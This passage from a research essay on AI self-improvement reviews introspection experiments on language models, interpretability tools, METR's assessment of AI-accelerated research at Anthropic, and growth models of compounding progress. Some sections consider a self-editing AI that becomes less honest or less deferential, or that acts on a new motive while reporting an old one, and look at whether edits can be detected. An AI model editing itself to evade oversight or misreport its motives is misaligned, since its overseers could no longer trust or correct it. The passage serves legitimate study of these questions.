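The table lists the changes roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The costs are for a model with a few billion parameters, and the other judgements are based on the experiments above.

| Change | Typical cost | Predictability | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Minutes | Fair for the target, uncertain elsewhere | Switch it off |
| One fact edit | Seconds to minutes | Good for that fact, poor after thousands | Subtract the stored change |
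| Merging models | Minutes per attempt, many attempts | Poor without testing | Keep the originals |
| Adapter | Minutes to hours | Fair for the target, can spread widely | Detach it, unless merged |
| Full fine-tuning | Hours to days | Much the same, with more forgetting | Restore a saved copy |
| Removing or adding layers | Quick surgery, then days or weeks of training | Fair for speed, poor for new ability | Restore a saved copy |
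| New architecture or learning rule | Up to a full training run | Poor until the run is well under way | Keep using the old model |

Ranking these changes by predictability alone would give a different order. A faster way to multiply numbers changes the training procedure, but it is the safest change of all because its output stays the same. Steering takes little compute and is easy to switch off, but it can have broad effects while it is on.

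Restoring a saved copy undoes any of these changes, but also every later one. Removing one old change while keeping the rest is difficult. Storing each change as an adapter in its own file allows this to some extent, but later adapters were trained with the earlier one in place and may not work properly without it. Once a hundred updates have been made to the same weights, as in the SEAL and SCoL experiments, there may be no way to remove one without affecting the others.

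## Tests of whether a mind knows how it works

If an AI system trained itself to ask for permission less often and became less honest as a side effect, it would need some way to find out. Ideally, it would know in advance which edits to avoid. Sotala's case for self-improvement relies on digital minds being fairly easy to understand. A mind might understand itself by reading its own documentation, code and weights, or by introspection, which means sensing what is happening inside it while it thinks. It might also be able to predict what a particular edit would do, which is the most important ability for self-improvement.

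Coding agents already find faults in their scaffolds by reading them. But a model that read a million weights at a time would need 2.8 million sessions to get through Kimi K3's, and it still wouldn't know what they did together. Documentation has a different weakness. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer only because it learned to do so in training, and it might give the same answer if its architecture changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore counts an accurate self-description as introspection only if it depends on the internal state it describes and the model didn't infer that state from its own earlier output.

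### Planting a thought

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, first published this study in October 2025. In the main experiment, Lindsey changed a model's internal activity and checked whether the model's account of itself changed too. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to Claude's activity in a new conversation, as in activation steering. In that conversation, Claude was told that a researcher might inject thoughts and was asked whether it detected one. To succeed, Claude had to answer coherently, report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identify the thought correctly.

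Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. In one failed trial with "ocean", it denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing planted, though the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent. The planted patterns also didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions where it would normally say "no".

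Lindsey also inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. Claude normally said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey planted the pattern for "bread" in Claude's internal activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depends partly on its earlier internal activity, and someone who tampers with that activity can change the account.

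In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Among coherent answers, Qwen reported a planted thought up to 54 per cent of the time, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 32 per cent. Neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. Three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had planted.

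The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't identify what it is. A model may name the right concept only because the planted pattern eventually pushes it to do so. Consistent with this, right answers tended to come later in a response than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped adding the pattern at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept much less. Suggestibility may also explain some of the detections. At one of the settings that gave the clearest results, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, though it reported planted thoughts more often.

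A model may also have information that it doesn't report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found signs in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had detected planted concepts, even though it denied noticing anything. When they gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to planted concepts rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms barely increased. The model's answers then carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had planted, out of a possible 3.17. This seems to be evidence against the idea that models sense only that something is odd, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that a planted pattern can keep affecting a model without the model recognising it.

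In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar and colleagues traced how the open model Gemma detects planted patterns. They report that one group of features makes "no" the default answer, and that planted patterns activate features in earlier layers that suppress this group. Training that teaches a model to refuse some requests seems to strengthen the default. When the researchers removed the pattern associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. A model may therefore be able to report much more than it does when simply asked what it notices.

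The most serious criticism, made by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, is that a model could pass Lindsey's test merely by noticing something odd, because the test has only normal trials and trials with a planted thought. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activity. Two open models often reported a planted thought in these trials too. Even when given a separate option for a manipulated prompt, the models couldn't tell the two kinds of interference apart. Small models may not even be detecting oddity. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that planted patterns made them more likely to answer "yes" to questions in general, even to whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

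Singh and colleagues couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, and they don't claim that models can't introspect. Even a vague sense that something is wrong could help a self-editing mind, much as a warning light helps a driver who knows nothing about engines. But a planted thought briefly disturbs an otherwise normal network, while an edit to the weights changes what is normal, so the edited mind may have nothing unusual to notice.

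### Predicting one's own behaviour

If a model has what philosophers call privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks, it should predict its own behaviour better than other models can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate.

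Later results are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such an advantage might come from other differences between the two models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that, in that study, models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar failure with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

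Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a fairer design. They trained each of two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour and, separately, the other model's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

Other work does find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations written by models from different families. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to explain their own internal processes did better than other models trained to explain those same processes. But models were also better at explaining similar models, so some of the advantage may come from similarity.

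Singh and colleagues note that Binder's model could have succeeded by simulating its own response, much as people can find out what they would answer by answering. This method wouldn't help a model choose an edit, because it can run only its present weights. Simulating the edited version would require the edited weights, so the model would still have to make the edit to find out what it does.

### Knowing what an edit has done

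A mind might at least be able to report an edit's effects afterwards. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested this by training preferences into a 32-billion-parameter model. Each of 100 fictional characters had random preferences about some product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and much less about its price. They trained the model only on choices between pairs of products, without showing it the preferences. They then worked out from the model's own choices how much weight it gave each feature, and asked it in a separate conversation to state those weights.

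After 1,000 training steps, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it stated had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose almost as well but never learned to describe their choices accurately. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation between stated and actual weights was negative.

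The difference seems to depend on where the network stores what it has learned. In the model that reported accurately, the preferences were in earlier layers, perhaps early enough that the parts that put things into words could use them. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10 to 20 of a smaller model's 40 layers, its reports became much more accurate.

The early stage of training is worrying for a self-editing mind because the mind could already be acting on a new motive while sincerely describing an old one. If the edit stopped at that point, the mismatch would remain. The mind's choices would reveal the change, as they did to the researchers, but only if someone tested the relevant kind of choice.

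### What people know about themselves

An upload would presumably have a person's powers of introspection, which are weaker than most people suppose. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way, so an observer could often explain it just as well.

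Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers in many such experiments had asked people about influences that only a comparison between groups could reveal. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on thoughts they are attending to, especially while still working on a problem. People don't attend to most of what the brain does, so this argument doesn't cover it.

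Later experiments support both sides. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed at most 26 per cent of the swaps, and often gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but an interviewer first helped some people to recall in detail how they had chosen. Those people noticed 80 per cent of the swaps.

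An upload might therefore learn to describe its decisions better, but it would not learn from any interview which synapses were responsible. It would start out knowing no more about its plasticity rules than we know about ours.

### Access and control

Knowing about a part of oneself and being able to change it are separate abilities. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) bases a proposal for comparing human and artificial minds on this distinction. A system has representational access to a part of itself if it has an internal description of that part, and causal control if its own operation can change it. A person given a complete map of their synapses still couldn't adjust any particular one. Conversely, a training algorithm changes weights without any description of what they do.

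Koch calls a change reflexive only when the system's description of itself helps to choose or carry out the change. By this standard, a coding agent that reads its scaffold, finds a fault and corrects it makes a reflexive change. The SEAL model wrote its own training text, which gave it some control over its weights, but it had no description of them. Koch also distinguishes a system's access to itself from its designers' access to it. For example, engineers can read every weight in a model even if the model has no description of any of them.

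Humans describe their goals and strategies fairly well but know little about how their brains carry them out. Koch's crossed-opacities hypothesis is that an artificial mind might have the reverse profile, knowing its low-level workings better than its goals and strategies. This would hold only if it could use a description of those workings to change them. Koch offers no experiments and doesn't think current systems have been shown to do this. The classification also depends on what counts as part of the system. If a model can call a tool that reads and edits its weights, the model and tool together have access and control that the model alone lacks.

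Researchers have tested whether models can control their internal activity at will. Lindsey asked models to write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". The internal pattern for the word was stronger when the models were told to think about it. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could discover for itself what to change. The model repeated a fixed sentence 50 times and after each repetition received a score based on some feature of its internal activity, such as how positive that activity was. It was told to maximise the score but not how the score was calculated.

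The expected change was statistically significant in 45 of 120 comparisons, but the effects were small and varied between models and datasets. This is weak evidence that models can deliberately change their own thoughts. A digital mind may not need that ability to improve itself, because it could change its weights if it had permission to edit its files.

### Explaining a model from outside

With such tools, a mind could study itself using researchers' own methods, known as interpretability, which have had some success. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. The tracing had revealed a method that the model did not report.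 But this kind of tracing gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Few studies measure how much of a behaviour such methods explain. Macar and colleagues tried to explain why Gemma detected some planted concepts more often than others. The planted patterns explained 44 per cent of the variation in detection rates, and the activity of 4,500 features in later layers explained 62 per cent. Those figures apply to one narrow behaviour, and it is possible to predict a detection rate without understanding every step that produces it.

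AI systems can now do some of this research. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising behaviour in other models and investigate it by editing their prompts. In one case, the open model Gemma misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When Claude renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Gemma had misunderstood what the code did because of the original names. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

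They then tested whether looking inside the model helped. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it used any of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into features or descriptions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. For the tool that produces free-form descriptions, the link appeared in 0.6 per cent of the cases where the change altered the behaviour.

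The same kinds of tools have done better at finding quirks that researchers deliberately trained into a model, because narrow training often leaves traces that appear even when the prompt is unrelated. For example, a model with a secret word may show signs of that word in conversations about other things. This is encouraging for a self-editing mind, since many of its edits would also be narrow. But the tools may be better at detecting the traces of an edit than at explaining how the mind worked before it.

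### Whether the outside view is enough

A digital mind that tests its edits on copies can improve without introspection. It could also have another model study it, which may work as well as studying itself if Karvonen and colleagues are right that a model has no special insight into its own behaviour. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes an agent whose description of itself comes from logs and test results, not from the model's self-reports. Nobody has built this agent yet, but the principle seems sound.

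Someone has to decide which edits to try and which side effects to look for, and some behaviour is too rare for ordinary tests to catch. A mind's sense of its own workings could help testers decide where to look, even if it is unreliable. It might also require less data. In a study that trained models to explain their own computations, self-explanation did about as well as a simple method based on similar past examples, with 0.8 per cent of the training data.

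The two approaches can also check each other. Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of an adapter that mattered when a model made a choice with those that mattered when it described its preferences. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models that didn't. A mind could use a test like this to decide how much to trust its own account after an edit, without first knowing the right answer. So far the test has worked only on preferences about five features of a product, which are much simpler than a motive such as honesty.

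## Observations of AI companies using AI to build AI

AI companies use their current models, together with their staff and very large computing budgets, to build the next ones, without waiting for a model that understands itself. A researcher with an idea for a better training method might ask a coding agent to write the code. Other agents run trial versions and look for faults, and people decide whether the change goes into the main training run, which produces a successor with new weights.

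An AI company using AI to build AI is very different from a mind editing itself. In the notation of the opening section, the improver, I, is the whole company, and most of it changes between one model and the next. The company hires people, buys chips and gives its staff better models at the same time. Anyone can test whether the successor is better, but it is much harder to work out how much of the improvement came from the earlier models, because nobody can run the same company again without them.

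### What counts as "self"

The companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, which Anthropic says it has not achieved. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) uses the term much more loosely, to cover AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) treats it as a matter of degree, describing the company's progress towards "full" self-improvement.

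A model that found one bug in its successor's training code would count as self-improvement under the loosest definition. The strictest definition would exclude even a company where AI did 99 per cent of the work and a person only approved the final training run, though its models might improve almost as fast as they would without that approval step.

The word "self" is also open to objection. Helping to train a successor doesn't change a model's own weights, and if the successor has different goals, as Salib fears, it is hardly the same self. If the company counts as the self instead, recursive self-improvement is decades old, because chipmakers have long used computers to design better computers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, raises the definition as a problem for regulation, since any rule about self-improving AI has to specify what it covers.

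Good's argument doesn't depend on the answer, so the useful measurement is how much sooner a successor arrives because its predecessors helped build it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, has made the most thorough attempt to measure how much AI research is speeding up inside an AI company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on eleven weeks of access to the company, including about 15 interviews with employees and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

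The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because different benchmarks share one scale, the index can follow progress after models have mastered the older tests.

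METR compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed this scale before and after October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one year, measured at its old rate. The 95 per cent interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the choice of method, which matters more here. A pace of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'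 models.

METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models already getting nearly everything right. Under the formula above, a rise from 98 to 99 per cent on a benchmark implies a gain in ability about 18 times as large as a rise from 50 to 51, so a few faulty questions can shift the estimate a lot when scores are high. The index also has the weakness that made chess ratings inconclusive earlier, because a ratio of 1.9 on this scale could be larger or smaller on another, equally reasonable one.

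Even if the acceleration is real, AI may not have caused all of it. METR guesses that AI caused most of it, perhaps about 80 per cent. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would then be moving at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. The old pace may also have been unusually slow. The 80 per cent is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because there was no comparison group, such as teams that had to work without AI.

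Readers can't properly check that judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't public, and said it did this because the information could help other AI developers. METR took no payment. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

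In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. Without these details, a reader of the public version might reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

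METR's assessment is still the best evidence that AI is making AI development faster, because outsiders carried it out and saw data that no company publishes. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life". According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a doubled pace could be a one-time gain, because whether the gains keep compounding depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

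### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's own evidence is mostly about how much work Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by the human working time it involves, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

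If Claude's 26 per cent took no human time at all, the staff could do about 1.35 times as much work. To do twice as much, they would also have to do the remaining 74 per cent about one and a half times as fast. This is possible, since they use Claude for much of that work too, but the 26 per cent figure doesn't establish it.

In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title as its September one, *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

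But the mix of tasks changed over those months, which could account for some of the rise. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of unusual ones. If researchers learn to hand over mainly routine work, and the routine share of tasks grows from 26 to 72 per cent, the overall success rate rises from 23 to 46 per cent with no improvement in the agent. OpenAI's agents have surely improved as well, but the published rates don't separate the two causes.

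OpenAI's staff are also using agents far more. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures measure what goes into research, so they count agents' work whether or not it produces anything useful.

In an interview in late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International reports that he also credited it with speeding up the lab's releases. More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company can release smaller improvements more often. Recursive self-improvement could also be a major factor without accelerating progress. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need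 increasing help from AI just to keep its progress steady.

### Why lines of code are a poor measure

Companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes, because it is easy to count. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase. But this share doesn't measure how much time anyone saved, even if it rises towards 100 per cent. A compiler, for example, writes all of a program's machine code without doing all the programming.

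Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so Amdahl's law applies here too. If coding takes up 40 per cent of the working week and AI does all of it instantly, the researcher works only 1.67 times as fast, because meetings, reading and waiting for experiments take as long as before. OpenAI explains in its September report that the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where engineers can't review code as fast as Claude produces it. Computing power is another limit, since a team with ten times as many experiments ready to run still has to wait for chips.

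The amount of code is a little more informative than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies a large gain, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher gets done.

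In one such model, research output is the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work:

output = √(code × other work)

With 8 times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If only half of the new lines are worth as much as the old ones, output only doubles.

At the other extreme, each piece of research needs code and other work in a fixed ratio. If coding took half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double the output of both code and research. An eightfold rise in useful code would then be impossible, so either the ratio isn't fixed or much of the new code has little value. A commenter on Kwa's post leans towards the second explanation. At the commenter's workplace, AI makes it easier to test product ideas in code, but people come up with good ideas about as often as before.

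Some of the extra code at Anthropic is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would presumably never have spent that time on them, so Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

### Which research skills are strong

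Claude is strongest when somebody else has set a clear goal. When Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. This comparison with people is informative, but the size of the gains depends on how inefficient the original program was, so real training runs should not be expected to become 52 times faster.

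Even within coding, AI agents' ability varies a lot. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) cites OpenAI's November figures, in which agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks involving monitoring training runs. They failed at about 75 per cent of those involving writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

Claude can also design experiments, at least when people choose the problem and write the scoring rules. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about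 $18,000 of computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Models still struggle with work that has no simple score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks drawn from Epoch's own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch concluded that AI could "not yet" automate its work. Designing graphics isn't AI research, but drafting a research article involves deciding which findings matter, which can't be scored as simply as speed can.

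When a task has no simple score, companies sometimes use an AI judge, which might favour answers like its own. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May, but a Claude model judged the results.

Anthropic also used a Claude judge in a test of Claude's research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. The judge, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Since the researcher had chosen badly every time, a model that failed to do better in 36 per cent of cases wasn't yet a very good guide. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well,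 the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. This shows that the judge didn't always favour AI suggestions, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias towards them.

OpenAI's researchers also complained to interviewers about agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pre-training for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

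Anthropic argues that this advantage may matter less than it seems, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Hanson similarly held that progress consists mostly of small innovations, though he used this to argue against a sudden explosion. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up research considerably while people still choose the direction. But having many easy experiments to choose from also makes the choice of direction more valuable, because somebody has to decide which ones to run on the available chips.

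### What researchers think about their own speed

Staff surveys and forecasts are weaker evidence than any of these measurements, because they record what people believe. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

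Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one literal reading of a fourfold productivity gain: Anthropic would value having its AI no more and no less than having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. A respondent who reports one could easily be thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most.

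Workers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

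That result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness. In a February update, METR (2026) judged that AI was probably speeding developers up more than in early 2025. But it could no longer measure the effect well, because many developers refused to do some tasks without AI and so didn't take part. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial underestimates the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. The original trial is still good evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

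METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR also objected that the report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

Better survey questions help somewhat. In its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of the work, and the answers can differ a lot. Someone who writes three reports in the time one used to take is three times as fast, but if the two extra reports are each worth a quarter as much as the first, they have produced only 1.5 times the value. METR considers surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, chiefly because they are cheap and can address questions that nobody could otherwise study.

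OpenAI instead asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, since 60 per cent of the people would then do all the work. That is far below the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll. The two surveys covered different companies and models, but asking people about giving up colleagues probably also makes them think harder about what AI can't do for them.

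Forecasts of where this leads are even weaker, except where they extend a measured trend over a short period. In June, Anthropic expected that by the end of 2026 AI could manage tasks that take a skilled person days. That forecast has held up. In November, METR estimated that the best public models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that is a goal rather than a forecast, and it depends on skills that are much harder to measure.

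METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* is a pilot study on forecasting what would happen if AI sped up AI research. It starts from the prediction of some economic models that many years of progress will take only months once AI automates AI research. This is harder to forecast than an election because no company has yet automated its research, so forecasters have no past cases to learn from.

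Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers' greater confidence could reflect their knowledge of unreleased models and how colleagues used them, or their choice to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress.

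## Growth models and whether improvements would compound

Whether AI progress would become explosive depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research and how much harder each further improvement is to find. Growth economists have a standard way of comparing these two effects. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use it to ask when there would be self-sustaining acceleration, meaning growth in AI capability that speeds up even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant.

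### The Jones model and the feedback loop

They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research in general:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when researchers can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Reaching the level of the language model GPT-2 took about 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, when the model was new. R is research effort, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, one of Thorstad's reasons for expecting a slowdown. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, a fourfold gain in efficiency halves the growth rate.

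An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. In Jones's equation, a 1 per cent rise in A changes the amount of improvement per year by (1 − β) per cent. This direct elasticity has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so these industries have needed more and more researchers to keep growing at a steady rate.

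AI adds a loop, because better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its two elasticities, and acceleration requires

E = d + a × b > 1

where E is the total elasticity and d is the direct one. The other two are a, the percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent better algorithms, and b, the percentage rise in the speed of algorithmic improvement from 1 per cent more capability. Suppose that d is 0.3 and a is 2. Then E is 0.8 if b is 0.25, 1.0 if b is 0.35, and 1.2 if b is 0.45. The table shows what follows if efficiency starts out growing at 100 per cent a year and E never changes.

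| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Time to a tenfold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the initial rate | 2.9 years | 14.9 years |
| 1.0 | Same as the initial rate | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the initial rate | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |

At 1.2, the solution to the equation is

A(t) = 1 ÷ (1 − t/5)⁵

which passes a million after about four years and eight months and goes to infinity after five years. At 0.8, efficiency is only 32 times its starting level by then. Good expected an explosion once machines could design better machines, but in this model AI could do all the research itself and still slow down if E were below 1.

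### Why the elasticities would change first

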